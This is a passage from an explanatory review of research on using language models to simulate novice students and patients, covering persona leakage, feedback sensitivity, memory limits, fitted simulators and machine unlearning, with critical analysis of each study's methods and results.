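About one in seven of the 3,339 utterances violated a profile, but this can't be taken as the system's normal failure rate because Xu and colleagues chose all 130 transcripts for having at least one violation found by human annotators. The table is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes the models made. Excess competence clearly dominated in the subtraction and science scenarios. In the adding scenario, which ran on the older GPT-4o, the two kinds of leakage made up at most 44.2% of violations. The others included cases where a simulated pupil couldn't do something it should have been able to do according to its profile.

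### Whether conversation makes leakage worse

Xu and colleagues then tested whether earlier failures from the subtraction and science scenarios would happen again. They always gave the model the pupil's profile and the teacher's question that had triggered the failure, but varied the conversation before the question. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, violated the profile again.

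| Conversation before the question | Subtraction | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Included in the model's instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Generated afresh by the model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The practical conclusion that a persona can pass when asked one question at a time and still fail in a conversation seems sound. It is less certain that conversation causes the failures. Every case came from a conversation in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, so replaying that conversation recreates the conditions under which it failed, while asking the question in isolation removes them. If the researchers had instead collected failures on isolated questions and added conversations to those, the difference might have been smaller or reversed.

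The replayed conversations may also contain earlier leaks, since the transcripts average almost four violations each. If Raphael borrows correctly in one turn, the model may be more likely to have him do it again. This could partly explain why failures were less frequent when the model generated the conversation afresh. The sample is probably also small, because the percentages are consistent with 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, each run three times.

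Four language models judged whether each new reply violated the profile. At least three of them agreed 86% of the time, and people decided the rest. People also checked about 200 replies on which the judges had agreed, and disagreed with the verdict on 19%. Random errors at that rate would not produce a gap as large as that between 61.7% and 90.0%. But the judges saw the conversation only when the model that wrote the reply did, so they may have been stricter in those cases. They also saw the original failure and why it counted as one, with an instruction not to assume that it had recurred.

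### Accepting any correction

In his profile, Raphael never learns to borrow, because the teachers were practising how to draw out a pupil's thinking. Someone testing an explanation needs a learner who can change their mind, but does so only when the explanation deals with their mistake. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) measured whether simulated pupils do this.

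They gave seven models a maths problem and a wrong answer that a known misconception would produce. The prompt told the model that it was a student who believed the answer was right. It then received one of three kinds of feedback from a teacher:

- Targeted feedback explained what was wrong with the misconception behind the answer.
- Misaligned feedback explained a different misconception on the same topic.
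- Generic feedback was always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

A "flip" is a change to the correct answer. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of flips after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A simulated pupil scores 1 if it flips after all targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 if it flips equally often whatever the teacher says. These are some of the results for arithmetic problems.

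| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective Flip Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either of the two sets of problems, even when the prompt suggested thinking about whether the feedback connected to how the student had approached the problem. The Llama models' scores are also less impressive than they look. The score can be split into two parts:

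$$\text{SFS} = (F_T - F_M) + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M - F_G)$$

The first part shows whether it matters which misconception the teacher explains, while the second shows only whether a detailed message works better than a vague one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.08, so most of its total of 0.10 comes from responding to detail, whether or not that detail is relevant.

The models were probably solving the problems themselves. One problem was to find x if |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The simulated student had answered 13, and the misaligned feedback explained a different point, that the bars apply to the whole expression. Qwen3-80B-Thinking nevertheless replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, and gave the correct answer. The teacher hadn't mentioned that fact, so the model must have worked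 out the answer without the feedback.

The simulated pupil starts with a wrong answer, so its score before the feedback is 0 and its knowledge gain equals the flip rate. With Qwen3 4B, an explanation of the right misconception produces a gain of 0.94, but an explanation of the wrong misconception produces 0.93, and "Can you try again?" produces 0.92. A learner who yields to any correction makes every explanation look effective, so the evaluator can't tell good explanations from useless ones.

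The hospital's editor can easily check for this. If the simulated patient says it now understands relative risk, the editor can start a new conversation and explain something irrelevant, such as what a placebo is made of. If the patient's mistake disappears in that conversation too, its disappearance after the first explanation is not evidence that the explanation worked.

The low scores are harder to interpret because the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to work out which feedback was relevant. Do and colleagues partly tested whether the models could infer the misconception by asking them to explain the wrong answer before they received feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it anyway.

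Also, no real pupils took part. Some mistakes are slips, which a child can correct when told to try again, and a child may also learn from feedback meant for a different mistake. Real pupils would therefore score below 1, though nobody knows how far below. But it is hard to believe that over 90% of children with a genuine misconception would lose it on hearing that their answer was wrong.

Training can make models more selective. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of the desired behaviour, which raised their scores by 0.09 to 0.555. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples, so the trained models are closer to the researchers' idea of a good simulated pupil, but not necessarily closer to children.

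A different measure rewards almost the opposite behaviour. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained individual simulators of chess players, language learners and maths students. It scored each one on how well it reproduced the person's own answers and how often it moved to the correct answer after a tutor's guidance. In chess, the simulators scored 0.51 and 0.91 on these measures, compared with 0.23 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 simulating the same people. The second measure has no control with irrelevant guidance, so a simulator that accepts all guidance gets a perfect score. It also compares the simulator's new move with the best move, not with what the player did after receiving advice.

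Yang and colleagues want this responsiveness because they use the simulators to train tutors, which wouldn't work with a simulated student who ignores all advice. Expert players rated the resulting chess tutor above one trained with a GPT-5.4 student. However, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor trained against a single simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator. If the simulator accepts any correction, the tutor could learn to just say "try again".

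### Compared with what learners say

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones on individual turns in a conversation, which neither the leakage study nor the flip experiment did. They took real online chats between maths tutors and middle-school pupils, stopped at each pupil's turn, and had a model write what the pupil would say next.

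With ordinary prompts, models gave too many correct answers. When the real pupil made a mistake, the models made the same one only 1% to 3% of the time. Even with a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that same conversation, they did so just 19% of the time. The models were also wordier, with one prompting method producing 10.9 words per turn, compared with 4.1 for real pupils. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while a model wrote a full sentence with thanks and the letter of the answer. Fine-tuning on real conversations fixed much of the style, but the fine-tuned models still reproduced no more than about 8% of the mistakes.

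A conversation shows only what a learner decides to type. In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they work, including half-formed ideas they would normally leave out. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 such utterances from ten university students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to continue each student's thinking as a novice would. One version of the prompt contained only the student's previous utterance, and the other added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

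To compare the continuations with what the students actually said next, Borchers and colleagues converted each text to a vector, u or v, and calculated the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which gives a value close to 1, while unrelated texts score around 0. The average was 0.16 with the short prompt and 0.19 with the long one. These values are low, but they are hard to interpret without a figure for how well one student's next words match another's. Two novices might easily differ as much, especially when one says only "Two atoms".

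The comparison with the preceding context is more informative. GPT-4.1's continuations were more similar to that context than the students' own next words were, by 0.22 with the short prompt and 0.44 with the long one. Part of this may be repetition, since restating the problem raises similarity to a prompt that contains it. But the examples suggest a real difference in thinking. After "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 gave a formula and a multi-step solution that linked glucose to hydrogen. When a student said they would get the second hint, it explained the entire method. An editor reading such a transcript would conclude that the novice was following well when the real student was asking for help.

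### Overestimating the learner

Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to predict whether each student would get the next step right. The students succeeded on about 36% of the steps, but the model's average estimate was 69% with the short prompt and 83% with the long one, which included more information about the student.

The estimates didn't identify the difficult steps either. When a step that a student got right was compared with one that a student got wrong, the model had given the first a higher probability of success 53% of the time with the short prompt and 57% with the long one, against 50% for guessing. When the model had to answer right or wrong, it was correct on 54% of the steps with the short prompt and 53% with the long one. Predicting failure every time would have been right for about 64%.

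This weakens the case for asking a model to predict a novice's answers when it can't convincingly play one. But predicting how one person will do on one step is much harder than predicting what share of a group will answer a question correctly, and the editor needs only the group prediction. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, although a smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, was overconfident in the same way.

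Human teachers have a similar problem, which education researchers call the expert blind spot. People who know a subject well tend to overestimate what beginners know and overlook their misconceptions. Borchers and colleagues suggest that models share this blind spot because they learned from textbooks and worked solutions, which leave out the hesitations and mistakes. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Models also don't always show this blind spot, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 overstated the difficulties of patients without a degree.

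If a model does have the blind spot, a simulated novice may not catch what an expert missed. The doctor who wrote the hospital's page may no longer notice that "relative risk" needs explaining. The editor uses a simulated patient to catch such omissions, but if the model misses them too, its approval adds little to the doctor's own. Teachers can at least partly overcome the problem. Do and colleagues cite research in which teachers' knowledge of common misconceptions was strongly associated with how much their pupils learned, beyond the effect of knowing the subject. The editor could similarly collect the mistakes that real patients make and test the page against them.

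### Whether stronger models make better novices

Xu and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and found that more capable models generally repeated fewer of the earlier failures. The choice of cases doesn't easily explain this, because GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 all had the advantage of being tested on another model's failures. Yet in the Norwegian reading study, stronger models were less like the pupils, outscoring them by more than weaker models did. The results of the flip experiment agree with those of the reading study. These experiments gave the models different instructions and defined success differently.

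| Study | What the model knew about the learner | What counted as success | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A detailed profile, with mistakes to make | Obeying the profile | Generally did better |
| Balog and Bakken | School grade, age and country | Scoring like real pupils | Did worse |
| Do and colleagues | A wrong answer, without its cause | Flipping only after relevant feedback | Did worse |

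The last result is partly built into the calculation. Do and colleagues measured capability by how often a model flipped after generic feedback, and the Selective Flip Score subtracts half of that number. If a model flips 95% of the time after both generic and misaligned feedback, it can't score more than 0.05. But other evidence supports the general pattern. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models that struggled with maths questions were better at simulating which ones pupils find hard. Weakness alone isn't enough, though, because *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes research in which weaker models matched students only incidentally.

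The two findings are probably compatible, because a stronger model is better both at following instructions and at solving the problem. If the profile says that Raphael subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, a stronger model is better at applying that rule to a new sum. If the prompt says only "5th-grade student", it gives the model no particular mistake to make, so a stronger model is more likely to give the right answer. Both findings could hold even for a single persona, because Raphael's profile is only a description. A model that follows it perfectly will keep making his mistake however well the teacher explains borrowing, which few real children would do.

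The effect of extra reasoning is also consistent with this account, since a model that reasons longer has more opportunity to solve the problem. GPT-5.5 broke the profiles slightly more often in conversation when it reasoned at length, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B flipped slightly more often than the standard one. Both differences are small.

Some support comes from *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which had one large model simulate students on a Brazilian science exam and varied what it knew about them. When the model simply played a student, it answered about 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for the real students. General restrictions on what the student knew hardly helped. The researchers then had the model use each student's earlier answers to predict the mistake that student would make on each question, and required it to make that mistake. Its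 average fell to 38%. This method changed several things at once and needs records that a hospital doesn't have, but it shows that a strong model can give a weak student's answers when the instructions are specific enough.

The same study shows that a role-playing model can also do worse than the people it simulates. On maths questions for Chinese third-graders, the simulated pupils got about 50% right, while real pupils got 83%. Jiang and colleagues treat this as another case of the model falling back on its own competence, but it looks more like the model exaggerating how much a child would struggle.

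A simulator may make the same mistakes as a novice and still have knowledge that the novice lacks. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examined Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of different strengths. When Maia-2 played at a weaker level, it kept its knowledge of the chess concepts that the researchers measured, and they could recover stronger moves from its internal state. They don't claim that language models work the same way. If some do, a simulated novice could match real readers on a test but reveal knowledge they lack at the first follow-up question.

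One could test the reconciliation by giving weaker and stronger models both a bare label and a detailed profile for the same group of real pupils, then asking the models and the pupils the same follow-up questions. If the reconciliation is right, the stronger models should resemble the pupils less than the weaker models do when given the label, and more when given the profile. If the stronger models follow the profile better but come no closer to the pupils, the profile is wrong, and a better model can't correct it.

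## Limiting what a simulated reader knows and remembers

A model given a persona prompt can still use the knowledge it is told to hold back. Researchers have also tried changing what the model has to work with by removing the text before it answers, fitting its answers to those of real readers, and training it to forget part of what it knows. Any of these methods would help the hospital's editor if the simulated patient then had trouble understanding the same sentences as real patients.

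### Answering from a few remembered facts

Balog and Bakken take the text away. Their memory bottleneck draws on research into working memory, which holds the facts a reader needs while taking in the next sentence. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that adults can hold about four items there, and children of ten or eleven probably hold no more than that. The simulator imposes a similar limit in two stages:

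1. The model, still playing a Norwegian fifth-grader, reads the text and writes down at most C propositions, each a single fact in its own words. It may not answer any questions yet.
2. A new prompt gives the model these propositions and a question, but not the text. The model answers from the propositions alone.

In single-pass reading, C is 4 and the model writes its record before it sees any questions, so it has to answer every question about the text from the same four facts. In targeted scanning, C is 2 and the model sees each question first, then searches the text for facts that seem relevant and writes a new record. Balog and Bakken took both values of C from memory research and didn't fit them to the pupils' answers. They chose 2 for scanning because a single fact can't answer a question that combines information from two places.

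Suppose the simulated patient reads the hospital's page once and records the stroke rates with and without the drug, the halved risk and the length of the trial. If the editor then asks about side effects, the model has to guess. A simulated patient that scans would go straight to the paragraph on side effects and probably answer correctly.

The table shows how far the two versions still were from the Norwegian pupils.

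| Model | Accuracy gap, scanning (points) | Accuracy gap, single pass (points) | Divergence, scanning | Divergence, single pass | Item difficulty, scanning | Item difficulty, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.8 | 3.7 | 0.475 | 0.093 | 0.455 | 0.301 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.7 | 12.4 | 0.467 | 0.170 | 0.417 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.6 | 9.6 | 0.418 | 0.122 | 0.415 | 0.355 |
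| GPT-5.4 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 0.618 | 0.188 | 0.397 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23.8 | 3.1 | 0.470 | 0.086 | 0.454 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 28.1 | 9.1 | 0.668 | 0.120 | 0.285 | 0.236 |

*Item difficulty is the Pearson correlation with the pupils' own item difficulties.*

With the full text in the prompt, Llama scored 27.9 points above the pupils, with a divergence of 0.679. Single-pass reading cut the gap to 3.7 points and the divergence to 0.093. Both single-pass reading and scanning brought all six models closer to the pupils on both measures, but scanning reduced the accuracy gap only a little. Most of the questions are about information in one place in the text, so a capable model that knows the question can usually find the right sentence, and two facts are then enough to answer it.

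Randomly flipping correct answers had produced almost the same divergence as single-pass reading and an even smaller gap in accuracy. But single-pass reading, which limits the reader's memory, matched children better on both hard and easy questions. Across six bands of questions, grouped by how many pupils got them right, the accuracy of Llama's single-pass answers differed from real pupils' accuracy by 6.9 points on average, compared with 13.0 for its flipped answers and 2.7 for the held-out pupils. For Gemini Flash-Lite, asking for a below-average reader did nearly as well as single-pass reading (8.2 points compared with 7.4), but the same request left Llama 28.4 points off.

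#### How much should a reader remember?

Balog and Bakken also varied C from 2 to 12 for single-pass reading with Llama and Gemini Flash-Lite. As C grew, the simulated scores moved further from the real pupils' scores, which suggests that the simulated pupils still scored slightly too high at C = 4. The correlation with the real pupils' item difficulties stayed flat or rose, so no single value of C was best for matching both scores and item difficulties.

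This makes it awkward to use the simulator on other kinds of text. The Norwegian texts have about five questions each, and a reader who remembers four facts can answer many of them, but a hospital page might contain thirty facts that matter. The editor could easily raise or lower the simulated patient's score by changing C. Working-memory research doesn't settle which value is right, because a patient who has finished the page also draws on longer-term memory. A score of 70% from this simulator is therefore not a prediction that patients will score 70%.

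Stronger models also remained less realistic under the same limit. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points off and Llama 3.7. The prompt specifies single facts but doesn't limit their length, so a stronger model may put more information into each one. It may also guess better from those facts, since the memory limit doesn't reduce its general knowledge or its skill at eliminating wrong options.

### Which questions the simulated pupil misses

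The editor mainly wants to know which passages confuse people, so the item difficulties matter more than the average score. The best simulator's item difficulties correlated with the real pupils' at 0.455, the highest figure in the table. Random guessing reached 0.409, and the two halves of the real pupils correlated at 0.895. Squaring these correlations shows that the best simulator accounts for about 21% of the variation in the pupils' item difficulties, compared with 17% for guessing and 80% for other pupils.

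Only four of the twelve combinations of model and strategy beat guessing on this measure. Only two beat guessing's score of 0.319 on the rank correlation, and the better one, Mixtral with single-pass reading, reached 0.370. An editor therefore has little reason to expect most of these simulators to find confusing passages better than guessing would.

The questions that require ticking every correct option, which explain the guesser's 0.409, may also explain part of the 0.455, since they are probably hard to answer from two facts too. Balog and Bakken report results by the kind of thinking a question requires but not by answer format, so one can't tell how much of the correlation would remain among ordinary multiple-choice questions.

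The 82 questions that require connecting parts of a text or judging it as a whole provide better evidence, and only three of them have this format. On these 82, scanning raised the correlation from 0.279 to 0.556 for Llama and from 0.405 to 0.594 for Gemini Flash-Lite. The sample is small, and the 95% interval around 0.594 runs from about 0.43 to 0.72. Still, a reader with only two facts would plausibly fail where a child has to combine several, so the simulator may be failing on these questions for a reason similar to why children find them hard.

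Scores near 100% seem to explain only part of the low overall correlations. Zhou and colleagues point out that when simulated examinees all score in a narrow band, estimates of item difficulty become unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly everyone gets right. Single-pass reading largely removed that problem for Llama, which then got more than a quarter of its answers wrong, about as many as the children. But its mistakes were mostly on different questions from theirs, and its correlation rose only from 0.241 to 0.301.

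#### Dropping facts at random

A further experiment suggests why. Balog and Bakken had the model list twelve important facts instead of four, then kept four of them at random. If the model were good at predicting what a child would remember, the random selection should have made the simulation worse.

| Version of single-pass reading | Accuracy gap (points) | Divergence | Item difficulty, Pearson | Item difficulty, rank |
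|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, model picks four facts | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Llama, four of twelve at random | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, model picks four facts | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, four of twelve at random | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.260 |

Random selection worked about as well, so the improvement over the plain persona comes mostly from having few facts, and the model's choice of facts adds little. The experiment doesn't compare important facts with trivial ones, because the model had classed all twelve as important.

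Random dropping preserved more of the order of difficulty than random flipping of answers, which had reduced the rank correlation to 0.065 for Llama. This is possibly because a reader without the relevant fact can still guess some answers from general knowledge, as children can. If so, the remaining correlation reflects how guessable the questions are more than how clear the text is.

So when a simulated patient with limited memory misses a question about the hospital's page, the most likely explanation is that the fact wasn't in its record, and the passage may have been clear. The opposite error, a correct answer about an unclear passage, is more dangerous because the model can clarify the passage while recording it. A model that reads "NWB left lower extremity" and has to record the fact in its own words will probably write that the patient must not put weight on the left leg. It will then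 answer correctly from memory, and the editor will leave the abbreviation on the page. Balog and Bakken acknowledge the general problem that their simulator limits how much a reader retains but stores it as accurate paraphrases, whereas a child may keep an irrelevant detail, miss the point or misremember. They claim only that limiting how much is retained brings the answers closer to the pupils', and their results support that.

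### People forget different things

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, tested a similar design on ten memory tasks, with 50 people for comparison. Their model can store four labelled notes while it reads and must then answer from those notes alone. Without this limit, all nine models were close to perfect on every task. On the digit-recall task, people recalled lists of 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled lists of twenty. Prompts that described a person with limited memory had little effect on most tasks.

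The four notes usually made the models' scores more like people's, but the effect varied by model when they answered questions about a Wikipedia passage from memory, the task closest to reading an explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical score distributions, similarity to people rose by 0.29 for Llama 3 8B and didn't rise for Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model can probably fit most of a short passage into four summaries, so limiting the number of notes doesn't restrict it much.

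The models' mistakes also differed from people's. When people got one digit of a list wrong, they got the next one wrong too 71.2% of the time. With the four notes, the figure was 94.1%, because the models tended to leave off the end of the list. With a prompt about limited memory, it was 56.1%, because they tended to reproduce the whole list with one or two digits changed. A simulator can thus roughly match the length of list that people remember without making the same mistakes, much as the simulated pupils did.

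Wang and colleagues then tried a task close to the editor's. They generated ten fictional biographies and wrote each one in four versions: one in simple language, one in harder language, one with the important facts repeated, and one with irrelevant information added. A hundred people each read one version, and the text disappeared before they answered ten questions about it. For pairs of documents, the researchers checked how often people and simulated readers did better on the same one. The best simulator, Llama 3 8B with four notes, agreed with people on about 65% of pairs. Without the notes, the same model agreed on about 47%, slightly less than chance. The notes did not consistently improve agreement in the other models.

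The human results in this comparison were noisy, because 100 people spread over 40 documents leaves only two or three readers for each. Even a perfect simulator would have disagreed with them fairly often, so 65% may understate how well the best simulator did. The result is also less relevant to the editor than it looks, because the researchers drew pairs from all 40 documents, and only about one pair in thirteen consisted of two versions of the same biography. The rest compared biographies of different people, with different questions. A simulator could do well on those pairs by recognizing which questions are easy, without being able to tell which version of a text is clearer.

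Showing the model how people answer can also make it more realistic. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the full responses of five participants on a memory task, its scores on that task moved closer to human scores. Responses from a different memory task helped very little, so a simulator fitted to one group's answers may be less realistic when used elsewhere.

### Fitting the simulator to human answers

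Soós and colleagues went furthest in this direction with KnowledgeGain. They began by measuring how much 30 science and engineering undergraduates learned about 30 research topics. Each topic had a paper's abstract, a professional news article, and a social media post or thread. It also had six questions written from the abstract, each with an "I do not know" option. The students answered the questions, read one of the three texts, and answered again without looking back at the text. Three groups of ten rotated through the formats, so every topic had readers in all three.

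Students got about 21% or 22% of the questions right before reading. They got 80% right after reading news articles, 75% after abstracts and 49% after posts. The gains from articles and abstracts did not differ significantly, but both were much larger than the gain from posts.

#### From students to simulated readers

The researchers then built a simulator on GPT-4o mini to reproduce these answers. It has four main parts.

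The personas are based on how the students answered, not on their age or education. Eight of the 30 students were "heavy abstainers", who say they don't know unless the answer is instantly obvious. Another eight were cautious readers, who remember only the gist, and seven were average readers, who misremember a key detail. Three were confident guessers and four were overconfident misreaders. The program assigns these personas to simulated readers in the same proportions.

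After reading an article or abstract, the model writes two different recollections of it and gives each a probability. The program picks one according to these probabilities, and the model then has to rely on this memory trace instead of the text.

The "I do not know" option lets a simulated reader abstain. Before reading, the model judges whether its persona would recognize the subject of the question. If the subject seems technical or unknown, the program records "I do not know" without prompting the model for an answer.

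Finally, the model outputs a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. It might give 40% to the first option, 25% to the second, 10% to the third and 25% to "I do not know". The program then draws one answer at random according to these probabilities, so two simulated readers with the same persona and recollection can answer differently.

These personas can misremember, which Balog and Bakken's accurate paraphrases don't allow for. The prompt for the average reader lists typical slips, such as missing a "not" or turning an increase into a decrease. Because the prompt calls for these slips, they may occur even when the text is clear. A simulator like this could produce a realistic number of misreadings without showing which sentences cause them.

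#### The fit and how to read it

To adjust the simulator's settings, Soós and colleagues minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the building block of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, between the students' answers and the simulated ones. For each question, let P be the shares of students who answered correctly, answered wrongly or chose "I do not know", and let Q be the same shares for simulated readers. The divergence is

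$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

where o runs over the three outcomes. It grows quickly when the simulator rarely produces an outcome that is common among people. The researchers added up the divergences for all questions and chose separate settings for the test before reading and for each of the three formats.

The next table shows what happened as they added the parts one by one.

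| Simulator | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Overall KL divergence | KL divergence per question | Correlation with students' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% | | | |
| Direct answers | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% | 4.953 | 5.099 | −0.063 |
| + personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 4.897 | 4.975 | −0.044 |
| + memory trace | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | 4.613 | 4.183 | 0.065 |
| + "I do not know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% | 0.381 | 3.653 | 0.272 |
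| + stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.023 | 1.934 | 0.263 |

Personas alone hardly changed anything, as in the Norwegian pilot. The memory trace helped more, though far less than single-pass reading did in that pilot. Its effect might have been larger if the researchers had added it after the "I do not know" option, because a reader who has forgotten the answer but must choose one will often guess right.

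The drop from 4.613 to 0.381 comes mostly from how the formula treats zeros. Students chose "I do not know" 24.1% of the time, and the first three simulators never chose it. The divergence is infinite when Q is 0 for an outcome that people do produce. The published values match the percentages in the table if one replaces the zero with about one in a billion, and this one outcome then contributes about 4.65 to each of the first three values. With one in a thousand instead, the memory-trace version would have scored about 1.3. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much more realistic the simulated readers became.

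Adding the option brought the simulated readers' share of correct answers closer to the students', but it also reduced their wrong answers from 22.4% to 8.5%, further from the students' 40.7%. The simulated readers now admitted ignorance where students held a mistaken belief. This difference matters more to the hospital, since a patient who knows that they don't understand can ask a nurse. Using stated probabilities raised wrong answers to 31.0%, which improved the overall pattern.

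That last step cut the overall divergence to about a sixteenth of its previous value, but the correlation between simulated and human gains fell from 0.272 to 0.263. If Soós and colleagues calculated the correlation over the 30 topics, its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.57, so the simulated gains may not predict at all which topics people learned most about. On individual questions, the simulated share of correct answers still differed from the human share by 33 points on average.

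The overall fit can be nearly perfect despite this because it pools answers from before and after reading, which an evaluator needs to keep apart. Suppose people get 20% of questions right before reading and 80% after, while simulated readers get 50% both times. The pooled figure is 50% for both groups, even though people gained 60 points and the simulated readers didn't improve.

The KnowledgeGain results show a milder version of this. The divergence was 0.090 before reading and 0.119 after reading posts, both well above the pooled 0.023. The simulated readers knew too much before reading and answered "I do not know" too often after reading posts, and both errors make the simulated gain too small. The divergence after reading was much lower for news articles (0.021) and abstracts (0.007).

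The table may cover only the posts, because the students' 35.2% is exactly the average of their scores before and after reading posts (21.8% and 48.6%), while the average over all three formats is about 45%. If so, the parts may contribute differently for articles and abstracts, where the simulator works better.

#### The same students twice

The researchers derived the personas, their proportions and the settings from data on the 30 students, then measured the simulator's fit against the same students' answers to the same 180 questions. They describe no held-out group. The overall divergence of 0.023 therefore shows how closely the simulator can be made to match these students, and the fit would probably be worse for new readers or new topics. Balog and Bakken's results are less exposed to this problem because they fixed C beforehand.

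The weak correlation is harder to excuse, because the correlation was only 0.263 even on the data the simulator was fitted to. Soós and colleagues accept that the simulator does not reliably predict the gain on a particular topic. They use it to filter generated articles and leave the final judgement to human readers.

A better check could use the existing data to derive the personas and settings from two of the three student groups on 20 topics, then predict the third group's answers on the other 10. An editor with 30 patients' answers to questions about earlier pages could run a similar check before relying on a simulated patient for a new page. If the simulator did no better than always predicting the patients' average score, the fitting would have added nothing.

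### Training a model to forget

Machine unlearning is meant to change what the model knows, which a memory limit or a fitted persona does not do. It involves training the model further so that it loses a chosen part of its knowledge and keeps the rest. Developers use it to remove private data or dangerous capabilities. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used it to create a novice programmer in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*.

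They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about 22 concepts in the programming language Python. They wanted the model to forget the 16 most common concepts and keep the other six. For each question in the forgetting set, they trained the model away from the correct answer and towards three plausible wrong ones. They used other questions to preserve the model's remaining knowledge, and set aside 730 questions on the 16 target concepts as a test. They increased the forgetting set in steps from 10% to 50% of the questions about those concepts, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

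The original model answered about 85% of questions correctly. After training on the smallest forgetting set it got about 75% right, and with the 40% set and larger ones it scored below 50%. An evaluator can therefore lower the score in steps, which a persona prompt seldom allows. In one example, the altered model also gave a believable wrong answer. Asked why a Python programmer would link a new error message to the original one, it said that this hides the original error from attackers. The link actually shows both errors, which helps the programmer find the cause.

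No human novices took the test, so the experiment can't show whether the model answers like one. Beginners might get 30% of these questions right, or 65%, and the evaluator would need a different amount of forgetting in each case. The model may also miss different questions than beginners do. Since the training rewards plausible wrong answers, the model may have learned to avoid the right option more than it has forgotten the concept behind it, whereas a beginner who doesn't know a concept still guesses right some of the time.

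Song and colleagues state in their abstract that unlearning produces more novice-like responses than prompting does. But their experiment compares the altered model only with the original, which wasn't prompted to act like a novice, and they list a comparison with prompting as future work. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim, though it may well be true, given how little most persona prompts achieve.

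#### What else the model loses

Song and colleagues also do not report separate scores for the six concepts that the model was supposed to keep. Without those scores, it is unclear whether accuracy fell because the model forgot the 16 concepts or because it became worse at Python questions generally.

Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, explain why the difference matters. A fact such as the capital of France has clear boundaries, so one can check whether a model still states it. A skill such as solving linear equations covers many kinds of problem and shares parts with other skills, so suppressing it can damage its neighbours. They work with prompts instead of unlearning, but their score would suit both. For K skills, let k be 1 if the simulated student should have a skill and 0 if not, and let a be the model's accuracy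 on it:

$$C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[k_i a_i + (1-k_i)(1-a_i)\big]$$

This C is unrelated to the number of remembered facts. If a model that should keep one concept and forget another scores 85% on the first and 50% on the second, C is 0.675. If it scores 50% on both, C is 0.5, even though its accuracy on the forgotten concept is the same. The score is also flawed because a perfect 1 requires getting every question on the forgotten concept wrong, which real novices don't do.

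For the hospital, training would have to remove the model's knowledge of what relative risk means but keep its understanding of percentages, since most patients know something about them. Choosing a small model that is already weak in the subject avoids this training, and *Take Out Your Calculators* offers some support for this approach in mathematics. But the evaluator can't choose the small model's weaknesses, which may include poor reading comprehension.

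#### Learning it again

Unlearning looks most promising for evaluation because a novice that has forgotten a concept should be able to learn it from an explanation. Song and colleagues tried retraining the altered model on the correct answers and, separately, having a second, unaltered model coach it. The coach explained each mistake, and the program trained the novice on the explanation before the novice tried the same question again. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, and coaching generally restored more. After coaching, the novice that had wrongly described the linked error messages chose the right answer and explained it correctly.

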